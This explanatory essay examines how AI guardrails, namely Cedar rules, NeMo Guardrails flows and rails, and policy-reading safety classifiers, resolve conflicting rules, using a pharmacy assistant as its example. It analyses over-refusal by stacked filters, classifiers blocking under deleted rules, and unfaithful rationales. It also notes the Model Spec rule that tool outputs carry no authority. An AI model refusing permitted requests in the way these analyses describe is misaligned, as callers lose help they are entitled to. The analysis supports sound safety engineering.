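Both versions are valid code, and a conflict test would accept either definition. They also fail differently when information is missing. An unverified caller may well not know what the doctor prescribed. If the program treats an unknown amount as "condition not met", reading 2 removes the duty to give the poison line in the calls where the caller knows least. The chain could write the rule so that an unknown amount counts as an overdose, but the regional authority's sentence does not specify that either.

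### Can anyone contest the translation?

A proof about one version of R2 applies only to that version, and the authority may have intended the other. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translate written policies into Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. Their guarantee assumes that the formal policy faithfully represents what the user intended. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not catch errors or omissions in the translation.

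A formal translation is at least a text that people can read and dispute. A model that interpreted "retrieve only what's needed" during each task would also apply some limit, but the limit might differ each time and nobody could inspect it. The limit of 50 in Mondl and colleagues' rules is written down, so anyone can object to it. One of their comments records that they replaced an earlier rule that had blocked urgent orders even when the user asked for them, contrary to the policy. Yu and colleagues could calculate the violation rate under both readings of "confirmation" because they had stated each one exactly.

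This reply persuades me for thresholds and exceptions, which are visible in the rules. It is weaker for omissions. Someone who read only the Cedar rules would not know that the clause on re-identifying patients had existed. Readers can learn of it only because Mondl and colleagues listed what they left out. Additions can be just as hard to notice. Two of Sankar and colleagues' rules are stricter than the written policy, and 164 of the calls their verifier stopped broke no other rules. They disclose this, but a customer whose request failed would probably have blamed the company's policy.

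The right people also need to see a translation before they can contest it. The regional health authority is unlikely to read the chain's Cedar files, and "overdose" might be defined in a separate program anyway. The chain could instead send the authority a list of sample calls with the assistant's response to each. A doctor without training in logic could still object to an entry such as "twelve tablets taken, four prescribed: poison line not given".

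## NeMo Guardrails: rules on the course of a conversation

Cedar can stop the pharmacy assistant from looking up a dose, but it can't enforce R3, which forbids the assistant from talking about a medicine. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, applies rules to the conversation. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *NeMo Guardrails* as a proxy between the user and the language model. Developers write *flows*, short scripts for how a conversation should go, in a language called Colang. For example, a flow might have the assistant decline to answer when a user asks about politics.

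Flows are one of five kinds of check, or *rail*, in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*:

- input rails check or change the user's message before it reaches the model;
- dialogue rails, which include the flows, steer the conversation once the software has worked out what the user wants;
- retrieval rails check passages fetched from a knowledge base;
- execution rails check calls to tools;
- output rails check or change the reply.

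An input or output rail can be a simple pattern search, a safety classifier or a second question to a language model.

### One message through the runtime

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* traces a question to an assistant that knows about a US jobs report: "how many unemployed people were there in March?" After any input rails, the software handles it in these steps:

1. It converts the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers designed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the five closest example sentences in the configuration.
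2. It puts those five into a prompt, each with its *canonical form*, a short label such as "ask about headline numbers". The language model reads them along with the conversation so far and writes a label for the new question.
3. If a flow covers that label, the flow determines the next step. If not, the software retrieves the five most similar flows and the language model predicts a next step from them.
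4. The language model writes the reply, using example replies and any retrieved passages. If the developer has written a fixed message for this step, the software uses that instead, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*.
5. Output rails check the reply. A flow can also add its own check, and one of NVIDIA's samples withdraws an answer if its fact-checking score is below 0.5.

In the example, the language model labels the new question "ask about headline numbers", but "ask about household survey data" would also have been easy to defend. The prompt gives the first label to "What is this month's unemployment rate?" and the second to a question about the number of long-term unemployed, and the new question resembles both. If the two labels led to different flows, the choice of label would determine what the assistant did.

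### R2 and R3 as flows

Leaving R1 aside, the pharmacy chain could write its rules like this in Colang 1, the older of the two versions NVIDIA documents. X is a medicine the chain does not sell.

```
define user report overdose
  "I've taken too many pills"
  "My son swallowed a whole packet"
  "She took an overdose"

define flow overdose                # R2
  user report overdose
  bot give maximum dose and poison line

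define user ask about unsold medicine
  "What are X tablets for?"
  "My father takes X tablets"
  "Do you stock X?"

define flow unsold medicine         # R3
  user ask about unsold medicine
  bot decline to discuss medicine
```

Suppose the caller in request A names the medicine and says "My father took twelve X tablets". The sentence reports an overdose and also concerns an unsold medicine, but the language model gives the message a single label:

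| Label | What applies | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| report overdose | R2's flow | the maximum dose and the poison line |
| ask about unsold medicine | R3's flow | a refusal |
| anything else, such as "ask about father's health" | neither flow | whatever step the model predicts |

The case in the last row can occur because the model can invent labels. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models produced a wide variety of labels, and they suggest matching an invented label to the most similar existing one.

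The result here depends heavily on the example sentences. "My father takes X tablets" shares almost every word with the request and would probably be its closest neighbour, although it describes an ordinary patient. If R3 had dozens of such sentences and R2 only three, all five examples in the prompt could come from R3, and the label "report overdose" might not appear in the prompt at all. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three examples for each label, based on tests with ordinary customer questions. That helps the software recognise each label, but one rule's examples can still crowd out another's.

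Baracaldo concludes that conflict resolution in NeMo Guardrails depends on a "stochastic nearest neighbor algorithm". She is right that it depends on similarity, but in the current version most of the randomness comes after the search. NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* gives an exact search as the default, so the same message should retrieve the same five examples every time. The language model that receives those examples may still generate different labels for the same message.

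A developer can remove that variation by letting the embeddings alone choose the label. Request A would then be treated the same way in every call, but it would always be refused if its nearest neighbour is the sentence about the father who takes X. The developer can also set a minimum similarity and a fallback label for messages below it, both listed in NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config*. Choosing the fallback involves a value judgement too. With "report overdose" as the fallback, a confused caller would get the poison line, but strangers with unclear questions would also get dose information.

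A static check of these two flows would find no conflict, because their triggers are different labels and nothing in the code indicates that one call can fit both. The record of the call would also miss the conflict. NVIDIA's sample log lists the label, the next step and the reply in order, so for request A it could show that the assistant correctly applied R3 to a question about an unsold medicine. An auditor would see no sign that R2 was relevant.

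### Priorities in Colang 2

In Colang 2, several flows can follow a conversation at once, and two of them can call for different actions in response to the same message. NVIDIA's *Defining Flows* explains that the software then takes the action from the flow with the more specific match, or chooses at random if the matches are equally specific.

Here "specific" has a narrow technical meaning. A match starts with a score of 1.0, and the software multiplies it by 0.9 for each detail of the event that the flow leaves open. The score does not measure how narrow a rule is in the legal sense, and it ignores what the flow matched earlier in the conversation. Both points matter for the following version of the pharmacy's rules:

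```
flow handling overdose              # R2
  user said regex(".*took.*tablets.*")
  bot say "Which medicine was it?"
  user said something
  bot give maximum dose and poison line

flow handling unsold medicine       # R3
  user said regex(".*X.*")
  bot say "I can't discuss that medicine."
```

The frightened caller says "My father took twelve tablets", the assistant asks which medicine, and the caller answers "X". R2's flow accepts any answer, so it scores 0.9. R3's flow specifies the text, so it scores 1.0 and takes priority. The assistant then refuses to discuss the medicine it asked about.

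According to NVIDIA's *More on Flows*, a developer using Colang 2 can give a flow an explicit priority between 0.0 and 1.0, and the software multiplies each of the flow's match scores by that number. A priority therefore can't raise a flow's scores, so to rank R2 above R3, the chain has to lower R3's priority.

Even that may not be enough. A message usually triggers a chain of matches, first in a small helper flow such as "user said" and then in the rule's own flow. The software compares the two chains from left to right and stops at the first difference. Under these documented rules, a priority of 0.5 on R3's flow would have these effects:

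| Version | R2's scores | R3's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | R3 wins |
| R3 has priority 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5 | R3 still wins at the first score |
| R2 uses a pattern that matches any text | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | random choice |
| Both changes | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5 | R2 wins |

An engineer who made only the first change could reasonably believe that R2 now came first, and an auditor who saw the priority line might believe the same. If R3's flow matched the message directly instead of through the helper, the priority would take effect immediately, but NVIDIA recommends helpers as good design.

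The chain could avoid part of the conflict by putting the poison line in a separate *interaction loop*. Flows in different loops do not compete, so the caller could get both the number and R3's refusal. This would preserve the half of R2 that doesn't require a dose. Two spoken messages might need more care, since NVIDIA's example combines a spoken greeting with an animated character's smile.

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about priorities in Colang 1. The architecture guide gives the language model's guess at the next step a priority of 0.9, so any flow written by a developer, with the default priority of 1, takes precedence. The reference page for the engine, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v1_0.runtime.flows*, describes a simplified system with no priorities, in which the first flow that can decide something is used. A developer who needed a guaranteed order would have to test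 which flow takes precedence.

### When any rail can block

Input and output rails take precedence over any flow. An input rail can reject a message, "stopping any additional processing", according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, the project's readme. If a rail against self-harm misclassified "took twelve tablets" as a request for help with suicide, the software would refuse before it reached R2's flow.

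The same thing can happen with output rails. Suppose the chain implements R1 as an output rail that blocks any reply containing a prescription dose for an unverified caller. R2's flow takes precedence, the model writes a reply with the maximum dose and the poison line's phone number, and the rail replaces the whole reply with a refusal. The caller doesn't get the phone number either, although R1 doesn't prohibit it. Output rails can also edit a reply, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, so a better version would remove only the dose.

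Editing can also cause conflicts. NVIDIA's sample configuration masks phone numbers in users' messages to protect their privacy. If the chain applied the same setting to the assistant's replies, it would mask the poison line's number.

By default the rails run one after another, and the first to block ends the process. In request C, where R1 and R3 would each cause a refusal, the log might therefore include only whichever came first. Developers can also run input or output rails in parallel to save time. This doesn't change whether a request gets through if the rails only allow or block, since one block is still enough to stop it. NVIDIA advises running rails that change the text in sequence, because running them in parallel risks *race conditions*, in which the result depends on which rail finishes first.

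Each new rail also adds its own mistakes. If five parties each add a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, and the errors are independent, a harmless request passes all five with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. Users then have about 9.6% of their harmless requests blocked, even though no single filter seems strict.

The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many requests are harmful. If 2% are harmful, a rate NVIDIA uses to illustrate another feature, 1,000 requests would include 20 harmful and 980 harmless ones, and the five filters would wrongly block about 94 of the harmless ones. Even if the filters caught every harmful request, more than four in five refusals would be mistakes.

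The total depends on how much the filters' errors overlap. The five filters would wrongly block 2% of harmless requests if they all made the same mistakes, and 10% if their mistakes never overlapped. Independent errors give a total close to that worst case. If every filter wrongly blocks the same 1% of harmless requests and their other errors are independent, the total is about 5.9%.

Similar filters seem likely to give somewhat correlated results. In the 2023 version, the input and output moderation rails both query a language model, so if one flags a sentence, the other could easily flag it too. In tests by Rebedea and colleagues with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two rails together wrongly blocked about 2% of helpful requests and stopped close to 99% of harmful ones, compared with 93% without the rails. But the harmful prompts were the most harmful in their dataset, so they were probably easier to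 tell apart from ordinary requests than a call about an overdose would be.

The 2026 test of the filter Jev, discussed earlier, is closer to the independent case. The model refused as many harmless prompts behind the filter as without it, so the two layers' errors apparently did not overlap. But the model refused only three, and independent errors would overlap on only about 0.3 prompts on average, so the test can't show whether the layers err independently or tend to err on different prompts.

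A lower total is not always better for the people affected. When errors are correlated, the filters refuse the same callers repeatedly, and rephrasing the question for another filter doesn't help. If one harmless call in a hundred reports an overdose, a filter could block every such call and still meet a target of 2% wrongful blocks. The chain would need a separate error rate for the calls that R2 is meant to protect.

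### The part of the configuration that decides

An auditor could understand both flows in the pharmacy's Colang 1 file in a minute, because each contains a trigger and a response in nearly plain English. This is an advantage over a rule encoded in a model's weights. But the auditor could not tell from the flows alone which of them applies to request A. That depends on six example sentences, an embedding model and a language model. An auditor looking for the rules would probably skip the examples, taking them for illustrations.

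The people who edit those sentences may not think of them as rules either. A support worker who added twenty real questions about unsold medicines, to help the assistant recognise them better, could move request A from R2 to R3 without editing a flow. Replacing the default embedding model, a two-line change, could have the same effect without altering any sentence. To guard against both, the chain could keep a set of overdose calls in many different wordings and check after every change that each caller gets the poison line's number.

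## Safety classifiers that read the deployer's own policy

NeMo Guardrails picks a rule by comparing a message with example sentences. With a newer kind of safety classifier, the deployer instead gives a language model the policy in ordinary English and the text to check, and the model outputs whether the text breaks the policy. The pharmacy chain could paste in R1 to R3 almost as the three parties wrote them.

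### From fixed categories to written policies

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It is never given the policy itself, so a developer who wants to change a rule has to retrain it.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, made the categories partly editable. It is a language model trained on a fixed list of harms, but the list also appears in its prompt, where a developer can remove or reword a category. Such edits do not erase what the model learned in training. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested two later versions of Llama Guard on records of software agents at work and found that they often labelled clear violations of a written policy as safe.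 In one example, a shopping agent buys alcohol against instructions, adds more than one cake and exceeds a $200 limit, none of which is harmful in the sense that Llama Guard learned.

A classifier can keep relying on the categories it learned in training even when it is given a policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3Guard, another classifier with a fixed list of harms, the policy that applied to each case. The larger version of Qwen3Guard caught six of the 267 cases that broke a rule.

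Later designs treat the built-in list as a default. *SingGuard* (2026) lets an operator use the whole list, narrow or expand its rules, or supply new ones, for example to meet regional requirements. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) accepts a custom policy in the prompt and lets the user set a score threshold for each category, much like those in AWS's rules. The DynaGuard classifier (2025) checks conversations against any list of rules the user provides.

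### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open-weight model in two sizes, called 120b and 20b. A check has four steps:

1. The developer puts the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message.
2. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, at a low, medium or high level of effort.
3. It returns a verdict in whatever format the policy asks for, from a single digit to a list of broken rules with a rationale.
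4. The developer's own software decides what to do with the verdict.

The model is based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Reading a policy for every message is slow, so OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find the messages worth checking. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its product launches. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, but with this model the developer can change a rule by editing a sentence. The system in *PolicyGuard* (2026), for instance, uses the smaller model to screen prompts before they reach a coding agent, and its user only has to configure the policy file.

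OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts:

- instructions on what to decide and how to answer;
- short definitions of key terms;
- criteria that separate violations from acceptable content;
- four to six examples close to the line, some on each side.

The guide warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. The model can still give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens.

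A stack of rules is hard to fit within these limits. A national medicines law is far longer than 450 words, so someone has to shorten it, and the guide suggests compressing each policy to 300–600 tokens when there are several. Shortening a law risks losing clauses, just as translating it into Cedar does. The guide also tells authors to state which policy wins in a conflict, which is sound advice, but they can follow it only after noticing the conflict.

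### Why accuracy falls as policies are added

In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one of them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
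| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% |

These scores look poor because small error rates on each policy add up, as they do when several filters check one message. If errors are independent, a model that is 95% accurate on each policy gets all of them right 77% of the time with five policies, 60% with ten and 46% with fifteen.

OpenAI does not state how many policies each test included, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the table. A score of 46.3% would fit a model that is 95% accurate on each of fifteen policies, or 86% accurate on each of five. With fifteen policies, a difference of about two points per policy would be enough to produce the 14-point gap between the larger safeguard model and its base model. As with filters, accuracy would fall more slowly as policies are added if the errors overlap.

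Policies in the same prompt can also interfere with one another. The user guide reports that each added policy causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", and Liao and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave their judges 57 rules together. If interference lowered the accuracy on each of fifteen policies from 95% to 94%, the joint score would drop from 46% to about 40%.

A classifier can misjudge a request under one policy without changing what the user gets. For request C, a classifier that flagged only R3 would still block the reply, but its record would leave out R1.

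Feng and colleagues trained their AdaGuard models to read a policy and a record of what an agent did, then name exactly the rules the agent broke. The test had 1,000 cases, with policies of up to 100 rules. The largest model gave exactly the right answer in 77.1% of all cases and in 77.2% of those with 51 to 100 rules.

Long policies therefore seem to have hurt performance little, but the comparison is loose because the cases with long policies also differed from the others in content and in how often a rule was broken. Feng and colleagues also ran each evaluation only once.

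The overall score also makes the model look better than it is, because half the cases contained no violation and a program that always answered "no rule broken" would have scored 50%. The published figures imply that AdaGuard was right about 484 of the 500 harmless cases but named exactly the right rules in only 287 of the 500 violations, or 57%. It recognised 411 of those violations, so it listed the wrong rules in about three out of ten correct alarms. A company that stored these lists as its audit record would often blame the wrong party for a justified refusal.

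Performance also depended on the test. These cases came from the same process as AdaGuard's training data, and GPT-5.2, a general model, gave the exact answer in only 52.7% of them. On DynaBench, a separate test built for DynaGuard, GPT-5.2 scored 82.9% and AdaGuard 70.7%.

### Deleting the rule that was broken

A correct verdict does not show that the classifier used the policy. If a message is abusive and the policy forbids abuse, the classifier may have applied the rule, or it may have learned in training that abusive messages are bad. To separate the two explanations, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took cases that broke one or more rules, deleted only those rules from the policy, and asked for a new verdict. Nothing in the remaining policy forbade the content, so the right answer changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

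| Model | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, built to follow user-defined rules | 36% |

In nearly two-thirds of cases, DynaGuard still reported a violation of a rule that was no longer in the policy. It did this more often than either version of the general model, although it was the only one of the three trained for this task.

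Li and colleagues also deleted the entire policy, and all three models then labeled almost everything safe. DynaGuard's output therefore does depend on the policy, but the presence of a list of rules may only make it more likely to flag something, with patterns learned in training determining what it flags.

These figures warrant caution, partly because Li and colleagues were presenting a rival classifier, LPG. The models were small, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning caught far fewer violations to begin with, so its 64% probably comes from a different and easier set of cases. Some of the remaining rules might also have covered the same behaviour, as when a ban on insults is deleted but a rule about respectful language stays. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but they compared it with a smaller general model, not with the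 same model before that training. In a mixed test that included deleted and reordered rules, LPG was right in 72.2% of cases, against 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B.

The experiment still shows a practical danger. Suppose the national parliament repealed R1 and the chain deleted it from the policy the same day. A classifier like DynaGuard might keep blocking replies that give doses to strangers, because they resemble the replies it learned to flag. An auditor who only compared the policy file with current law would miss the problem, because the two would match.

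### Shuffling the rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether the order of the rules affected the verdict, which it should not if the policy gives no order of priority. They ran each case with the rules in their original order and in changed orders:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed orders | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
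| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost the most accuracy even though most of its verdicts stayed the same. The verdicts that did change usually went from right to wrong. GuardReasoner, which also reasons before it answers, became more accurate on average while changing about a third of its verdicts. Average accuracy can therefore hide how much individual users are affected.

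The order of rules can affect a classifier's decision without anyone intending it. Cedar is designed so that the order has no effect, while XACML's first-applicable method gives it a documented effect.

### The same image under different policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced rules rather than removing them as Li and colleagues did. Their benchmark contains 265 images and 28 policies, which cover seven subjects such as nudity, privacy and cultural sensitivity. Each test question combines an image with seven policies, one for each subject. For nearly every image, the right answer is to allow it in some questions and block it in others.

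Song and colleagues' Policy Shift Score measures whether a model changes its answer when it should. It uses pairs of questions that have the same image and subject but opposite right answers, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The researchers average the results for each combination of image and subject, then average across those combinations.

A classifier that blocked every image would score zero, although it would still get an F1 of about 67% if half the images deserved blocking. A coin flip would be right on both sides of a pair 25% of the time. Many models did worse than that:

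| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

A score below 25% means a model tends to give the same answer under both policies. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but almost never changes its answer about an image when the policy changes, so someone who saw only the F1 might wrongly think it was following the policy.

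Training can reduce this weakness. Song and colleagues trained a classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. Training penalized the model unless it gave "block" a clearly higher score under the stricter policy. Without the penalty, its F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%. The classifier also did fairly well on 12 policies left out of its training, with a Policy Shift Score of 70.4% compared with 73.8% on familiar ones. But the new policies had the same subjects and style as the old ones, so they were much easier to read than a foreign statute would be.

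The benchmark combines its seven policies the way Cedar combines prohibitions, so an image is blocked if any policy blocks it. For cultural sensitivity, Song and colleagues wrote a halal and kosher policy that blocks pork and alcohol but allows beef, and a policy for India that blocks beef but allows pork and alcohol. Their "global" policy combines these prohibitions, blocking all three as well as tattoos. A company that used it everywhere would apply each community's prohibitions to all the others, and a user in Tokyo whose picture of a steak was blocked would have trouble guessing why.

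Two of the privacy policies are even less compatible. One, for social media, blocks images of identity documents and bank cards. The other, for a bank's identity checks, blocks everything except those two, so no image could satisfy both policies. The benchmark never reveals this conflict because each question includes only one privacy policy. If a real system loaded both, the classifier would correctly block each image, but none of its verdicts would show that the policies together allow nothing.

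### R1 to R3 in one policy

The pharmacy's three rules could go into a single policy for checking the assistant's draft replies:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the assistant's draft reply breaks any rule.
Return a verdict, the IDs of the broken rules and a rationale.

RULES
R1: Do not state a dose of a prescription medicine
    to an unverified caller.
R2: If the caller reports an overdose, state the maximum
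    safe dose and the number of the poison line.
R3: Do not discuss medicines that the chain does not sell.
```

R2 appears here as a real duty, which Cedar could not express. A classifier can report a violation because of something that a reply leaves out. Suppose it makes no mistakes. For request A, it would judge three possible replies as follows:

| Draft reply | Verdict | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|
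| gives the maximum safe dose and the poison line | violation | R1, R3 |
| gives only the poison line | violation | R2 |
| declines to help | violation | R2 |

Every row is correct. If the assistant drafts the first reply, the record lists R1 and R3 but does not show that R2 requires the sentence R1 forbids. The software then blocks the draft and probably sends a standard refusal, which breaks R2. If the software checks only drafts from the model, the classifier never receives that refusal, and the log would show that the guardrail worked as intended.

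The table also suggests a way to find such conflicts before launch. Any reply either states the maximum safe dose or does not, so the chain could write a minimal draft of each kind and submit both to the classifier. If it rejects both for good reasons, no acceptable reply exists. This test takes little effort and works on rules in plain English, but somebody first has to think of an overdose call, whereas a solver could produce one from formal rules.

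When rules conflict, a real classifier's mistakes can decide which one prevails. It might approve the first draft because advice about a poison line resembles the safe content in its training data. OpenAI's guide includes a ready-made policy for protecting teenagers that lists a very similar sentence as an example of acceptable safety advice. The father would then get the dose, and the regional authority's rule would prevail over the national parliament's, but the record would show "no violation". Nobody would have chosen that ranking, and a different classifier might produce the opposite one.

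The chain could follow the guide and add a line stating that R2 overrides R1 and R3 when someone reports an overdose. The first draft would then pass. But in the guide's suggested output format, the field for the broken rule is empty when there is no violation, so the record would not show that R2 had overridden a national law. The chain would have to ask for the priority rule as a separate field.

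It would also have to check that the classifier obeys the added line. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark for this skill. Its policies contain exceptions that waive another rule under certain conditions and may impose a requirement of their own. The model has to predict which rules a conversation breaks once the exceptions are applied. These questions have a right answer because the policy specifies which rule has the higher priority. Some classifiers receive instructions that interfere with such exceptions. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a separate model with the same name as Feng and colleagues' classifier, and its prompt instructs it to evaluate each numbered policy independently. If it followed that instruction exactly, it would report a violation of R1 even when R2 was supposed to override R1.

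Song and colleagues used another method to produce the correct answers for their benchmark, and it would suit the pharmacy well. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed alcohol, and a program applied fixed logical rules to the majority answers. The pharmacy could similarly use a classifier only for questions such as "Does the caller report an overdose?" and "Does the reply state a dose?", and leave the decision to formal rules. A static check could then find the conflict between R1 and R2, and the log would show which facts led to the refusal. The classifier could still get a fact wrong, and a vague rule would still produce a vague question, but people could examine the two kinds of error separately.

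### Whether a rationale shows which rule decided

OpenAI's guide recommends an output that lists rule IDs and a short explanation, which resembles the audit record that a rule stack needs. The guide claims that a model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale. But the technical report warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly, partly because it wants the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring.

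According to *ConsisGuard* (2026), a rationale is sound only if it applies the policy correctly and the verdict follows from it. A rationale can fail by quoting R1 accurately and then approving a dose, or by drawing a logical conclusion from a rule that the policy does not contain.

The usual training methods give little reason to expect that a rationale describes how the model decided. To train LPG, Li and colleagues had a larger model write explanations, but first told it the correct verdict so that it would justify the right answer. Song and colleagues did the same for one version of PolicyShiftGuard. A model trained on such texts learns to write a good case for a given verdict. LPG does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that produce no words, then prints only a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues describe this as auditable. An auditor can look up the cited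 rule but can't see how the model arrived at it.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports more direct evidence. When the researchers had a classifier write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. They suggest that the model often reaches the verdict before it writes the reasoning, but a model that reasoned well would also reach the same verdict each time. The stronger evidence is that a model trained to give the verdict immediately did as well as one trained to reason first, so on those tests the written reasoning contributed little to accuracy.

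*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the rationales that safety classifiers give for their judgments of images. Some rationales described details that were not in the picture, and others misinterpreted real details as dangerous or harmless. Both problems were widespread, and neither larger models nor more accurate ones consistently had fewer of them. A deployer could therefore buy a better classifier and see fewer wrong refusals, but still log equally unreliable explanations.

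Reasoning can nevertheless help a model follow a policy. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on the deletion test from 64% to 82%, and the Policy Shift Score of a larger general model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6% to 29.8%. These gains do not show that any particular rationale is true. Reasoning did not help PolicyShiftGuard, whose F1 was 64.6% when Song and colleagues trained it to reason first and 76.9% when they trained it to answer at once.

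*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that most classifiers that explain their verdicts come without any test of the second point, whether the explanations are faithful. The classifier it presents marks the phrases in a message that support its verdict, and its developers did test whether those explanations are faithful. For request A, it might mark "twelve tablets". That would show an auditor which words supported the verdict, but not which party's rule the classifier had applied to them.

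Deleting rules gives better evidence, because it tests what the classifier does instead of what it writes. Suppose the assistant drafts an answer to request C that states the usual dose, and the classifier blocks it. The chain could run the same draft again with different rules removed. A classifier that followed the text would give these verdicts:

| Rules in the policy | Verdict | Broken rules |
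|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | violation | R1, R3 |
| R2, R3 | violation | R3 |
| R1, R2 | violation | R1 |
| R2 | no violation | none |

The pattern shows that the refusal is overdetermined, meaning that either R1 or R3 alone is enough to block the reply. Deleting only one rule would not have revealed this, because the reply would still have been blocked. Trying every combination is easy with three rules but impractical with thirty, so the chain would then have to start with the rules that the rationale names.

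The last row is the most informative. If the classifier still reports a violation when only R2 is left, the cause is its training. The refusal then comes from the company that trained the classifier, which none of the policy's rule IDs could have identified.

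## Layered instructions in natural language

Many deployers rely on natural-language rules, without a separate classifier or formal rules. These come from the model maker's specification (which shapes the model's training), the deployer's system prompt and the user's request. The model, rather than a separate program, has to compare the rules and decide which take precedence while it writes its answer. It relies mainly on a ranking of the parties that give it instructions.

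### Levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's ranking is part of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In the edition of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec only | nothing |
| System | the Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | root; a system message can also replace the Spec's own rules at this level |
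| Developer | the deployer's messages, plus defaults in the Spec | root and system; the deployer can replace the defaults |
| User | the user's messages, plus defaults in the Spec | all higher levels; deployers and users can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | the Model Spec only | any higher level, even by implication |

OpenAI's Model Spec treats a deployer's system prompt as a developer message, because OpenAI reserves system messages for itself. A user who asks for realistic pirate talk implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

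To work out which instructions apply, the model first collects all of them, from the Spec and from the conversation. It then drops any instruction that:

- conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher instruction that applies;
- has been replaced by a later message at the same level;
- looks like a mistake.

If two root principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction".

The order has changed before. Until September 2025, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as System, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The newest edition dates from 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it reorganises the document around five values and updates the chain of command. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared it with an earlier edition and found the chain of command "fundamentally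 unchanged". One rule, on controlling and reporting side effects, moved from root to user level, so a user can now waive it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the document.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution for its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 ranks the same parties in the same order of trust, with Anthropic first, then deployers, then users. But it treats this order as a rough guide and gives users some protections that a deployer cannot remove. For example, Claude should direct a user to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions.

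OpenAI makes a similar commitment to "trustworthy safety-critical information", but only for its own consumer products such as ChatGPT. It encourages deployers to do the same but doesn't require it. If the pharmacy chain forgot to put R2 in its prompt, the caller would therefore have a firmer claim to the poison line's number under Anthropic's document than under OpenAI's.

### Request A under a ranking of parties

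Suppose the chain builds its assistant on an OpenAI model and writes R1, R2 and R3 into its prompt. The ranking then treats the four rules like this:

| Rule | Party that made it | Message that contains it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no dose to unverified callers | national parliament | the chain's prompt | developer |
| R2: maximum safe dose and poison line | regional authority | the chain's prompt | developer |
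| R3: no unsold medicines | the chain | the chain's prompt | developer |
| R4: short answers, no warnings | the user | the user's message | user |

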